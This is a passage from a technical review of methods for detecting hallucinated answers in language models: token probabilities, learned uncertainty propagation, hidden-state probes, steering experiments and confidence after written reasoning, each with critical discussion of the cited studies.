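For each position in a span, Snel and Oh measured how well several signals separated the hallucinated tokens at that position from all tokens outside spans. The signals were entropy, perplexity, the probability and logit of the chosen token, and three summaries of all the logits (mean, variance and L2 distance). At the first token of a span, entropy and perplexity had AUROCs close to 0.8 for all four models. At later positions, no signal had an AUROC much above 0.5. Even these later results may slightly overstate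 how well the signals worked, because Snel and Oh reversed any signal whose average AUROC was below 0.5.

Comparing tokens only within a single response gave the same average pattern, but the AUROC at the first token varied widely across responses. A warning system that monitored entropy as the text appeared would therefore work well on some responses and badly on others.

Some of the contrast may arise because the first token of any new name or fact tends to be more uncertain than the tokens that complete it, whether the fact is right or wrong. The comparison set included both first and later tokens of correct names and facts, and the more predictable later tokens would make the first token of an error stand out. Snel and Oh checked whether correct text shows a similar pattern, but they grouped its tokens by position in the response rather than within a name or fact. They also had to leave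 out the first token of each response, because its distribution differs from those that follow whether or not it is hallucinated. A stricter test would compare the first tokens of wrong facts with the first tokens of right ones, and would probably give a lower AUROC.

An error can also begin after the first answer token. If the right answer is "John Adams" and the model writes "John Tyler", the error begins at "Tyler". If the model dates Napoleon's death to 1825 instead of 1821, the error begins at the last digit. Snel and Oh's results are therefore a reason to read the probability at the token where an answer could go wrong. For many questions that is the first answer token, but for years and for names that share an opening it is a later one.

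### Learning how far doubt should carry

One could also keep the later probabilities and correct them for doubt about what came before. Vazhentsev and colleagues start from a token's two possible histories, in which the previous token was either right or wrong. Let cᵢ be the chance that token i is right, and pᵢ the probability the model gives it. Then

cᵢ = pᵢ × cᵢ₋₁ + gᵢ × (1 − cᵢ₋₁)

Here gᵢ is the chance that token i is right even though the previous token was wrong. The model supplies pᵢ, and cᵢ₋₁ comes from the previous step, so only gᵢ is unknown.

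For the "ton" in "Charleston", c₁ is 0.35 and p₂ is 1, so the unknown g₂ determines how much the earlier doubt lowers the confidence. If nothing right can follow a wrong start, g₂ is 0 and the corrected confidence is 0.35, the same as the sequence probability. If the second token would be right regardless of the first, g₂ is 1 and the confidence stays at 1. If g₂ is 0.5, the corrected confidence is 0.675.

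The formula is a standard rule of probability, but using it this way requires two assumptions. The first is that the model's probability of writing a token equals the chance that the token is right, given that the previous one was right. This underestimates the chance when several wordings are correct. The second is that only the previous token matters. In support of this, Vazhentsev and colleagues report that Gemma 7B's attention was highest on the immediately preceding token in 76% of cases. They acknowledge that the assumption doesn't strictly hold, since a token usually depends on several earlier ones.

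They estimate gᵢ with a regression, usually a linear one. Its inputs are the attention weights between the token and the one before it, from every layer and attention head, together with pᵢ and cᵢ₋₁. (Attention weights determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier token.) To train the regression, they rearrange the formula:

gᵢ = (cᵢ − pᵢ × cᵢ₋₁) / (1 − cᵢ₋₁)

They then need values for c. In the simpler version, a token counts as right if it appears anywhere in the reference answer, and wrong otherwise. This is crude, because a correct synonym counts as wrong and a common word can count as right by accident. The case where the previous token counts as right also needs separate handling, because the formula's denominator is then zero. A second version adjusts the labels with AlignScore, a trained measure of whether two texts agree in content.

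Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the method, which they call TAD, on three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and nine datasets. They report a prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves when the least confident ones are discarded. Discarding at random gives 0, discarding the worst answers first gives 1, and a negative value means worse than random. These are some of the results for Gemma 7B.

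| Dataset | Quality measure | Sequence probability | TAD | TAD with AlignScore labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (short answers) | Accuracy | 0.828 | 0.782 | 0.784 |
| CoQA (short answers) | Accuracy | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| SciQ (short answers) | Accuracy | 0.806 | 0.820 | 0.834 |
| TruthfulQA (long answers) | Accuracy | 0.520 | 0.563 | 0.505 |
| PubMedQA (long answers) | Word overlap | −0.455 | 0.576 | 0.007 |
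| XSum (summaries) | Word overlap | −0.329 | 0.502 | 0.541 |

TAD helps a great deal on long texts, although a simple length-normalized score already reached 0.527 on PubMedQA. Measuring quality by word overlap also favors TAD, because its training labels are higher for words that appear in the reference. But this doesn't fully explain the improvement. When quality on XSum was measured with AlignScore instead, the simpler version of TAD still scored 0.257, compared with −0.116 for sequence probability.

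The method adds little on short answers. Sequence probability did better on two of the three short-answer datasets for Gemma, and Vazhentsev and colleagues say they expected this because they designed the method for long texts. In a two-token answer, uncertainty can pass only from the first token to the second, and multiplying their probabilities already accounts for all of it. The attention weights may not help on short answers either. On CoQA, a version that used only probabilities scored 0.712, above both the full method and sequence probability. But on XSum, dropping the attention weights cut the score from 0.541 to 0.265.

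TAD also needs reference answers for training, unlike the methods it was compared with in these tests. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it for Llama 3 8B on every dataset except the one used for testing, its score on XSum fell from 0.579 to 0.210, which was still better than the alternatives. On CoQA, its score rose slightly, from 0.657 to 0.675. Once trained, TAD added 0.1% to the running time, whereas methods that drew five extra samples added 340% to 460%.

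The later conference version, *Unconditional Truthfulness* (Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025), also gives the regression the uncertainty scores already computed for earlier tokens, so uncertainty about one token can affect scores more than one step later. Training now has two stages because those scores come from the regression itself. The paper reports substantial improvements on ten datasets over other methods that learn from labelled data. RAUQ, from an overlapping group (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025), also passes uncertainty from token to token, but it uses attention patterns already present in the model and needs no labelled data.

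## Probes on hidden states before, within and after the answer

In case B, the probability of "ton" does not reveal the mistake in "Charleston", but a probe on the hidden state at that token might still detect it. How well a probe detects such mistakes depends partly on which token's hidden state it uses.

### Training a correctness probe

A developer trains each probe on hidden states from one layer and one position, such as layer 16 at the last answer token. In Mistral 7B each of these vectors has 4,096 numbers, h₁ to h₄₀₉₆. From several thousand labeled answers, logistic regression finds a weight w for each number and a constant b, so that

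P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b)))

is high for the answers marked right and low for those marked wrong. The developer repeats this at other layers, keeps the layer that does best on a separate validation set, and measures the AUROC on a third set of answers. Each position needs its own probe, since weights fitted at one position may not work at another.

A hidden state reflects only its own token and the earlier ones, so a probe's position limits what it can detect. A probe at the end of the question comes before the answer, so it gives the same score whether the answer is "Columbia" or "Charleston". If the answer is "Charleston", a probe at "Charles" can respond to the wrong start, and a probe at "ton" can respond to the whole name.

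How well a probe works also depends on the layer it is trained on. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, trained small neural networks on the layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and compared seven rules for choosing a layer. Averaged over five question-answering datasets, the AUROC was 0.60 with the worst rule and 0.73 with the best. The best layers were in the middle of the network, but their exact position depended on the model and the dataset.

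Comparing a probe with a raw token probability gives the probe an unfair advantage. The developer fits thousands of the probe's weights to labeled answers and uses more labels to choose the layer, while a token probability uses no labels. If a model made more mistakes about sport than about geography, a probe could get a better AUROC just by detecting which questions are about sport. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained on the same labels, with only the answer's token probabilities as input. Without that baseline, a probe's higher AUROC doesn't prove that the hidden states contain more information about correctness than the token probabilities do.

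### The signal is strongest at the answer

Researchers had usually placed probes at the last token of the prompt or the last token of the response. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) also tried the positions in between. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The ten datasets included trivia, arithmetic, film reviews, and sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. The models generated free-form answers with greedy decoding, and Orgad and colleagues excluded refusals.

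One of the paper's examples is a response that begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The exact answer tokens are the ones that, if altered, would change whether the answer is right, in this case "Hartford".

On TriviaQA, a probe already had a fairly good AUROC at the end of the question. The AUROC fell as the response began and peaked at the exact answer tokens. It rose again near the end of the response, but stayed below that peak.

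| Reading | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the last exact answer token | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Probe at the token after the exact answer | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Probe at the last generated token | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Lowest probability among exact answer tokens | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
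| Lowest logit among exact answer tokens | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Lowest logit in the whole response | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

For Mistral 7B Instruct, a probe at the last generated token did worse (0.71) than one before the model generated anything (0.76). For the base version of Mistral, the probe's performance barely dropped at the end of the response. The base model's lowest logit also had the same AUROC over the whole response as over the exact answer tokens, which suggests that its responses contained little besides the answer.

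The pattern also holds on tasks other than trivia. In 39 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, a probe at the last exact answer token or the one after it did at least as well, to two decimal places, as a probe at the end of the question or of the response. The exception was base Mistral on deciding whether one statement follows from another, where the probe's AUROC was 0.88 at the end of the question and 0.84 at the last exact answer token.

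Orgad and colleagues also found that probes worked better on the last exact answer token than on the first. That makes sense for an answer like "John Tyler", which only becomes wrong at "Tyler". But their tables don't include the first exact answer token, so it is unclear how much worse a probe there would do. The token after the answer did about as well as the last token of the answer, which suggests that a probe on both would add little.

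### Probes against probabilities

The lowest probability among the exact answer tokens is a good alternative to the probe because it automatically picks out the token where the model was least confident. It requires no training, and on TriviaQA it matched the probe for both base models. So for these models and questions, there is no sign that the hidden states contain more information about correctness than the probabilities do.

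For the instruction-tuned models, the probe had a higher AUROC than the lowest token probability, by 0.11 for Mistral and 0.04 for Llama. The probe's AUROC was nearly the same in the base and tuned versions, while that of the lowest probability fell from 0.85 to 0.74 for Mistral and from 0.82 to 0.79 for Llama. Perhaps instruction tuning made the output probabilities less informative but changed the hidden states little. Orgad and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the base and tuned models also received different prompts.

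Some of the improvement over older methods comes from the choice of token, which doesn't require a probe. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the lowest logit had an AUROC of 0.63 when taken over the whole response and 0.75 when taken over only the exact answer tokens.

The probe's lead was much larger on some other tasks. On WinoBias, a set of sentences about men and women in stereotyped jobs, the probe for Mistral 7B Instruct reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.57 for the lowest probability. But labels could help a great deal on this task. Language models tend to go wrong when the right answer contradicts the stereotype, as when "she" refers to a developer, and a probe could learn from the labels that such sentences usually lead to errors. The probe already reached 0.82 at the end of the question, before any answer, which fits this explanation.

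### Finding the answer in a longer response

Probing at the exact answer requires locating that answer in the response. When the possible answers formed a short list, Orgad and colleagues used simple text rules. For open questions, they first searched the response for the known correct answer. If it wasn't there, they asked Mistral 7B Instruct to copy out the short answer, and they dropped the question if five attempts failed.

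This procedure finds right answers mostly by text matching and wrong ones mostly with a model. The model might include an article or a title that a text match would leave out. The probed token would then differ slightly between right and wrong answers, and a probe could learn that difference. Orgad and colleagues dropped failed extractions to avoid a related bias, but this doesn't remove the difference in method. Using a model to extract every answer would remove it. When they had each of the four models extract answers from its own responses on 1,000 TriviaQA examples, the extraction succeeded 95% to 99% of the time.

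Wang and colleagues, who mainly studied which layer to probe, proposed a rule that takes less computation. They place the probe at the last token of the first sentence, because models tend to state the answer early. Using this position instead of the last generated token raised the average AUROC of every detection method they tested, including methods that use no probe. The gains were much larger for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which often continued to the 30-token limit, than for Mistral 7B Instruct, which usually stopped after one sentence. When asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, Llama answered no, then noted that both were American and changed its answer to yes, so a probe at the last token would read a state that mixes both answers.

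Their main comparison doesn't include exact answer tokens, so it shows only that the end of the first sentence works better than the end of the response. They prefer the end of the sentence, arguing that exact answer tokens can't be located without the true answer or a second model. The extraction test by Orgad and colleagues shows that the true answer isn't strictly necessary, but using a second model does add computation. When the prompt asks for a few words and nothing else, the ends of the answer, the sentence and the response nearly coincide.

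In a smaller test, probes also did better at the last answer token than at the last prompt token in all six comparisons. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, trained the probes on answers in English or Hindi and tested them on a mixture of the two languages. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.876 to 0.953 at the last prompt token and 0.924 to 0.991 at the last answer token.

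These figures are weak evidence, however. The prompts included a passage containing the answer, so the probes detected departures from a given text rather than gaps in knowledge. Singh also marked answers by the words they shared with a reference answer, and fewer than 1% of Mistral's answers in Hindi or in the mixture were marked right. That rate is so low that many good answers may have been marked wrong for being in the wrong language or script. If so, a probe at the end of the answer could score well just by detecting the language.

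### Probes rarely transfer between tasks

If hidden states had one general signal of whether an answer is right, a probe trained on trivia should also work on arithmetic. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the others. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, and earlier researchers had taken similar results as evidence of a general signal.

Two details weaken that evidence. First, Orgad and colleagues counted a reversed signal as a success, so an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7. A developer with no labels for the new task wouldn't know to reverse the probe's scores. Second, the transferred probes rarely had a higher AUROC than the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, which needs no training.

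Probes did transfer between some datasets that require similar skills, both among three sets of factual questions and among three sets that test common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals of correctness, each tied to a skill. The results would also fit a less interesting explanation, that each probe learns which kinds of question and answer go wrong in its own dataset, and similar datasets share some of those patterns. In either case, a probe's AUROC on the task it was trained for is weak evidence of how well it will do on a new one.

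### Question difficulty

A probe applied before the model answers can only distinguish between questions, so its AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question measures something like difficulty. The rise to 0.85 at the exact answer could come from information about whether this particular answer is right, or from further signs that the question was hard. For example, the model may tend to give a famous name when it has learned nothing about the subject.

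The figures in the table can't distinguish these explanations because they cover only one greedy answer per question. Bulut's early probe, for example, did well on attempts pooled across problems but no better than chance among attempts at the same problem, though it read only the start of a long solution.

One experiment by Orgad and colleagues compared answers to the same question. They drew 30 answers to each question at a temperature of one and selected the one the probe scored highest. On all three tasks they tried (trivia, pronouns and arithmetic), this was more accurate than greedy decoding, a random pick or the most frequent answer. A probe that detected only the question's difficulty would score all 30 answers alike, so selecting by its score would be no better than picking at random.

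The gain depended on how the 30 answers were distributed. It was minimal on trivia questions that Mistral 7B Instruct usually got right, but reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups, such as questions where the model usually gave one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. These group figures somewhat exaggerate the probe's skill, because greedy decoding almost always fails on questions that the model mostly gets wrong, and nearly any method that sometimes picks a different answer will beat it.

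The experiment still shows that the output of a probe at the end of the answer depends on more than the question. It doesn't show that the probe selects answers better than token probabilities do, because Orgad and colleagues didn't try selecting the answer with the highest sequence probability. In case B, that rule would choose "Columbia" every time. They also report accuracy rather than within-question AUROC, so their result can't be compared directly with other scores.

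They interpret the gains as a gap between what a model encodes and what it writes, since the model kept producing a wrong answer while its hidden states favored the right one. The experiment doesn't fully support this interpretation, because the labels used to train the probe may supply information that the model itself lacks. It is even harder to establish whether the model believes the answer that the probe selects.

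Orgad and colleagues also sorted questions by the pattern of the 30 sampled answers, then trained probes to predict the pattern from the hidden states of the greedy answer alone. Across the four models, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model repeated one wrong answer at least half the time. Like first-token confidence and semantic agreement, probes therefore seem to detect scattered guesses much better than errors the model makes consistently.

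### Signals from the question and from the answer

A probe at "Columbia" could respond to the relation between Columbia and the question about South Carolina, or to something in the answer alone. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, tried to separate these two sources in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four question-answering datasets. They use this same question as an example, in which the exact question tokens are "South Carolina" and "capital" and the exact answer token is "Columbia".

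In their main experiment, Luo and colleagues blocked attention to the exact question tokens. For a probe at layer k, they set the attention weights from all later tokens to these tokens to zero in every layer up to k. The text stayed the same, but the hidden states at the answer could no longer receive information from "South Carolina" or "capital". They then applied the probe again. They called a case question-anchored if the probe's classification of the answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse, and answer-anchored if it stayed the same.

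The probe's output changed a great deal in the first group and hardly at all in the second. This is less informative than it looks, because Luo and colleagues defined the groups by whether the verdict flipped. Splitting the cases this way would produce one group with large changes and one with small changes even if they all lay on one continuous scale. Whether a verdict flips also depends on how close the score was to the threshold, so a drop of 0.03 is enough to flip it from a score of 0.52, while a drop of 0.4 is not enough from 0.95.

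Other results support two kinds of signal more strongly. Before any blocking, Luo and colleagues measured how strongly the probe's decision depended on attention from the answer to the question. The values formed two clusters, one near zero and one much higher. Blocking randomly chosen question tokens had little effect on either group.

They also replaced the subject of a question with the subject of another one, so that the original answer was no longer correct. For example, the question about South Carolina might now name a different state, with "Columbia" still as the answer. A probe that relies on the match between question and answer should then change its prediction from right to wrong. The prediction changed this way much more often in question-anchored cases than in answer-anchored ones, and replacing random tokens had less effect in both groups. This test of the grouping is partly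 independent of the first, but both experiments disturb the same part of the question, so a borderline case would tend to flip in both.

In a third experiment, Luo and colleagues removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone. The probe's output changed substantially in the question-anchored cases but stayed about the same in the answer-anchored ones, so the probe depends little on the question for some answers.

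Luo and colleagues also used the grouping to improve prediction. They trained one probe for each group, plus a third that predicts from the hidden state which group a case belongs to, and used the third to weight the other two. For Llama 3 8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.776 to 0.812 on TriviaQA and from 0.702 to 0.746 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Replacing the specialized probes with two ordinary ones gave only 0.787 and 0.712, so most of the improvement comes from separating the groups. Training the method still requires labeled answers and the blocking experiment.

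### Answer style

Whether "Columbia" is a correct answer depends on the question, since it is the capital of South Carolina but not of Ohio. If a probe's output for a bare name stays the same when the question is removed, that output can't depend on whether the name answers the question correctly. It must depend on some property of the answer itself, such as how well known the name is or how the model phrased it.

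Longer answers complicate this. In Luo and colleagues' example, the response goes on to say that Columbia houses the South Carolina State House. Without the question, such a response keeps most of its content, and the model could still process the claim as one about South Carolina. The experiment would be more informative if it separated bare names from answers that restate the question.

Luo and colleagues' findings on the two groups suggest that answer-anchored signals partly reflect a lack of knowledge. The models were less accurate in answer-anchored cases and, when asked, responded more often that they couldn't answer the question with confidence. On PopQA, these cases also involved less popular entities. Perhaps a model that has learned little about a subject produces recognizable guesses, and the probe learns to detect them. Such a probe would help a developer catch errors, but it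 would fail on correct guesses and on fluent but wrong answers about familiar subjects.

The form of an answer can also distort plain probabilities. When the task is to decide whether one statement follows from another, the models choose among three labels. For base Mistral on this task, Orgad and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.02 for the average probability of the exact answer tokens, and 0.49 for the lowest probability. An AUROC of 0.02 means that wrong answers almost always had a higher average probability than right ones. Unless the figure is a misprint, right and wrong answers must have differed systematically in something that has little to do with doubt, such as which label the model wrote. A probe trained on the same answers could use that difference.

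To test directly whether a probe responds to style, researchers could pair the same answer with two questions, one that it answers correctly and one that it doesn't, and compare the probe's scores. Replacing the subject of the question comes close to this test. The frequent flips in question-anchored cases show that a probe can respond to whether the answer fits the question, though the answer-anchored cases show that it often doesn't.

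### Information that the model uses

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) did this for verbalized confidence in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly testing the company's open model Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA.

Gemma first answered each question. A second prompt then gave it the question and its answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model might work out its confidence only when it reaches the end of this request. Or it might already have done so by the end of the answer and retrieve the result later. The hidden state at the line break can help to decide between these, because it can't reflect a request that comes after it. (The prompt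 did open by announcing an answer that the model had given before, which may have been enough to set off some checking.)

Kumaran and colleagues first trained probes on Gemma's hidden states to predict the confidence it would state. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in stated confidence that the predictions explain, where 0 matches always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. R² was about 0.2 for the hidden state at the colon just before the answer, from which the model computes the probabilities of the first answer token. It rose to about 0.75 at the line break just after the answer.

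These probes predict Gemma's rating of its answer, so the later position may not have as large an advantage for predicting correctness. Some increase is unsurprising because the rating should depend on the answer, which the model hasn't written yet at the colon.

To see which positions affect the rating, Kumaran and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the 25 answers that Gemma had rated most confidently, did the same for the 25 it had rated least confidently, and took the difference between the two averages. In a technique called steering, they then added a small multiple of this vector to the hidden state at one position, or subtracted it, and checked whether the stated confidence changed.

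| Position | Probe for stated confidence | Effect of steering on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Colon before the answer | Weak (R² about 0.2) | None |
| First answer token | – | None |
| Last answer token | – | Clear |
| Line break after the answer | Strong (R² about 0.75) | Clear |
| Token after the line break | Much stronger than at the colon | None |

The last row is the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't appear to use. A probe could predict stated confidence from the token after the line break, yet changing the hidden state there had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues could also predict correctness at several positions where steering did nothing. A good probe result therefore doesn't show where a model assesses its answer, even at the token where the probe works best.

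Steering could in principle work by adding something artificial to the hidden state. In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues instead transplanted the state at the line break from one question to another. When a question that Gemma had answered with high confidence received the state from a low-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, and the opposite transplant raised it. Transplants between questions with similar confidence ratings had smaller effects, so the state carries information about confidence in addition to the content of the particular answer.

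Replacing the answer's tokens with averages over other answers reduced Gemma's confidence to the lowest level. Restoring only the original hidden state at the line break, at a single layer, brought back part of the confidence, while restoring the state at the next token brought back none.

Kumaran and colleagues then blocked attention between tokens to trace how information about the answer reaches the rating. With a short version of the prompt, preventing the final token from attending to the line break changed up to 21% of the ratings. Preventing it from attending to the question and answer changed about 10%, the same as blocking an irrelevant token. Preventing the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, with the strongest effect in earlier layers. Information about the answer therefore seems to pass first to the line break and from there to the rating. With the full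 prompt, however, preventing the final token from attending to the line break made no difference. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information then travels through the more than one hundred tokens of instructions in between.

Kumaran and colleagues found that six summaries of the answer's log probabilities, including the average, the minimum, and the values at the first and last tokens, together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Adding the hidden state at the line break explained another 38%. This regression used different settings from the one behind the R² of 0.75, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. They conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, separately from the process that produced the answer.

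The results show that stated confidence reflects more than token probabilities, but not that the additional information makes it more accurate. On these questions, Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 for correctness, compared with 0.75 for the average log probability of the answer tokens. Some of the additional 38% could therefore reflect biases that change the rating regardless of whether the answer is correct, such as higher ratings for certain topics.

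The line break also mattered in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In Magistral Small, which reasons in writing before it answers, transplanting the state at the line break still shifted the rating, but replacing that state with an average had no noticeable effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the reasoning text gave the model other copies of the same information. A probe at the last token of the reasoning predicted stated confidence about as well as one at the line break.

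## Short answers given after written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning often contains the answer. If it includes "so the capital must be Charleston", the model only has to copy the name in its final answer. The first answer token then gets a probability near 1, whether or not Charleston is right. In a direct answer, that token's probability could reflect most of the model's uncertainty about which city to name, but after reasoning, the earlier text almost determines the token, as it does the "ton" in "Charleston".

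### The sum over reasoning paths

A probability read after one piece of reasoning depends on that reasoning. To find how likely the model is to give answer a to question q at all, one has to add up every reasoning text r that it might have written:

P(a | q) = Σᵣ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

Suppose a model reasons before naming the capital of South Carolina, and only two lines of reasoning are possible. It writes either that the state moved its capital inland or that the capital is the state's oldest city.

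| | "Moved inland" | "Oldest city" | Sum over both paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the path | 0.60 | 0.40 | |
| Probability of "Columbia" after it | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.602 |
| Probability of "Charleston" after it | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.398 |

If the model takes the second path, a developer who reads the answer token sees a confidence of 0.98 in "Charleston", but the model names Charleston in only about 40% of its attempts. The entropy over final answers is 0.97 bits. The choice of path removes most of that uncertainty, leaving only about 0.1 bits on average when the model reaches the answer.

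A path can also lower an answer's probability, as the second path does for "Columbia". But the model usually writes the answer its reasoning favors, so the probabilities read at written answers are too high on average.

### Forking tokens

The two paths might first differ at a single token. Suppose both begin "South Carolina's capital", and the next token is "moved" with probability 0.6 or "is" with probability 0.4. That choice almost completely determines the tokens that follow. The token after "capital" is then a forking token, meaning that a different choice there would probably lead to a different answer.

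A forking token is easy to miss. If the reasoning has 50 tokens and the other 49 are certain, the length-normalized likelihood of the whole text is still 0.99. The lowest token probability would show this fork, but in real text the least certain token often just selects one of two phrasings that lead to the same answer.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for decisive tokens in responses from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. At each position in a response, they substituted other likely tokens, let the model finish the text many times and recorded the final answers. A sudden change in the distribution of answers from one position to the next marks a fork. They found many forks well before the answer, some at punctuation marks, so the decisive token need not be an answer token. The method needs far too many samples for everyday use.

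### Approximating the sum with an attention chain

Nobody can sum an answer's probability over every possible reasoning text, because the number of texts grows exponentially with length. The simplest estimate is to sample several complete responses and take the fraction that end in that answer. With enough samples, this fraction converges on the sum, but each sample requires generating new reasoning.

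*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes UQAC, a method that takes less computation because it needs only one response. UQAC starts at the answer tokens and uses attention weights to find up to three earlier tokens that influenced them most. It then finds the tokens that most influenced those, and repeats this until it reaches the question. Models tend to attend heavily to the first token of the prompt and to the most recent tokens, regardless of their content, so UQAC ignores the first token and gives less weight to the last ten. It keeps at most ten tokens from the resulting chain, choosing those whose logits most resemble the logits at the answer.

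UQAC multiplies the probabilities of these tokens by the probability of the answer. If the chain behind "Columbia" includes "moved", and the chain's other tokens each have probability 1, the score falls from 0.99 to 0.594 (0.6 × 0.99), close to the full sum of 0.602. But uncertainty about wording lowers the score even when it doesn't affect the answer. If the only alternative to "moved" had been "relocated", the score would still be 0.594, although both words lead to "Columbia".

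To correct for this, UQAC replaces one chain token at a time with each alternative whose probability is above 0.01, recomputes the product and adds the results. This gives about seven versions of the chain on average, which the model can process in parallel. Because the rest of the reasoning stays the same in every version, the sum leaves out different arguments that reach the same answer. It also leaves out alternatives at points where the reasoning could have gone another way, if the attention weights don't lead back to those points.

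Li and colleagues tested nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics questions (GSM8K and the harder MATH) and on BBH, a mixture of reasoning tasks. They sampled the results so that half the answers were right and half were wrong. On such a set, a method that scores every answer 1, or every answer 0, has an ECE of 0.5.

| Score | GSM8K AUROC | GSM8K ECE | MATH AUROC | MATH ECE | BBH AUROC | BBH ECE |
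|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product over answer tokens | 0.607 | 0.484 | 0.739 | 0.437 | 0.661 | 0.381 |
| Product over whole response | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.790 | 0.500 | 0.636 | 0.453 |
| UQAC | 0.613 | 0.336 | 0.695 | 0.258 | 0.667 | 0.242 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.664 | 0.289 | 0.795 | 0.158 | 0.795 | 0.316 |

UQAC reduces ECE considerably, but it ranks answers no better than the plain answer tokens do, and worse on MATH. The lower ECE is also weaker evidence for UQAC than it seems, because any method that lowers scores near 1 will reduce ECE when half the answers are wrong. The replacement step brings UQAC closest to the sum over paths, but it can only raise scores, and removing it reduced ECE further on all three datasets (to 0.280, 0.216 and 0.221), though AUROC also fell slightly.

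The product of token probabilities over the whole response had a higher AUROC than the answer tokens on both sets of mathematics questions. Li and colleagues attribute this to length, because wrong responses tended to be longer, and longer texts have smaller products. The advantage shrank for a version of DeepSeek-R1 whose right and wrong responses on GSM8K had similar lengths. Sampling five responses gave the best AUROC on MATH and BBH, but the two values and their margins of error are identical, so one may be a copying mistake.

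### Answer tokens against the whole response

If the uncertainty lies in the reasoning, averaging token probabilities over the reasoning and the answer should give a less overconfident estimate than averaging over the answer alone. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compares these averages for five open models on three sets of mathematics questions, of which GSMHard is the hardest. These are the results for two of the models, using the arithmetic mean.

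| Model and dataset | Accuracy | ECE, answer tokens | ECE, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.053 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3 8B, GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.144 |

For Qwen3 8B, the ECE of the answer tokens equals the error rate on both datasets, as it would if every answer, right or wrong, scored almost exactly 1.

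The whole-response average had a lower ECE than the answer-token average in all fifteen combinations of model and dataset. With length-normalized likelihood, it was lower in fourteen. But much of this improvement comes from the reasoning tokens' lower probabilities, which pull down scores that were too high. After Ma and colleagues recalibrated both averages with labeled answers, the whole-response average had the lower ECE in eight combinations and the answer-token average in six, with one tie.

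A lower ECE doesn't show that the reasoning tokens are better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Ma and colleagues don't report AUROC, which measures this separation. Their main evidence on it is a graph for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. The running average of token probabilities starts out the same for right and wrong responses, then tends to rise for right ones and fall for wrong ones as the text continues.

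The Brier score, which provides a rough check, is the average squared difference between the confidence assigned to an answer and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Better calibration and better discrimination both lower it. For Llama on GSM8K, assigning every answer a confidence of 0.824, the model's accuracy, would produce a Brier score of 0.145. The whole-response average has a Brier score of 0.131, and the answer-token average has one of 0.167 before recalibration and 0.134 after. Since both can score below 0.145, both contain some information about which answers are right.

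Confidence can also be read just after the answer. Ma and colleagues appended a request to judge the answer and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. For Llama, the ECE was 0.030 on GSM8K but 0.465 on GSMHard, so "True" was more probable than "False" for many of the wrong answers on GSMHard. Appending the request used 88% fewer extra tokens on average than repeating the whole question and response in a new prompt, and calibration was about as good.

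They also tried to recover some uncertainty by holding the reasoning fixed, randomly switching off parts of the network several times, and measuring how much the distributions at the answer tokens varied. This reduced Llama's ECE to 0.152 on GSMHard. However, they had to use labeled answers to choose how much of the network to switch off, separately for each model and dataset. They acknowledge that the method also can't capture uncertainty about other reasoning the model might have written.

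### Difficulty shows early and correctness late

Zhou and colleagues measured where the useful information is in a response. They gave five models (two Qwen3 models, two Gemma 4 models and GPT-OSS-20B) 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition and 198 science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered every question 512 times, so the researchers could measure both cross-question and within-question discrimination.

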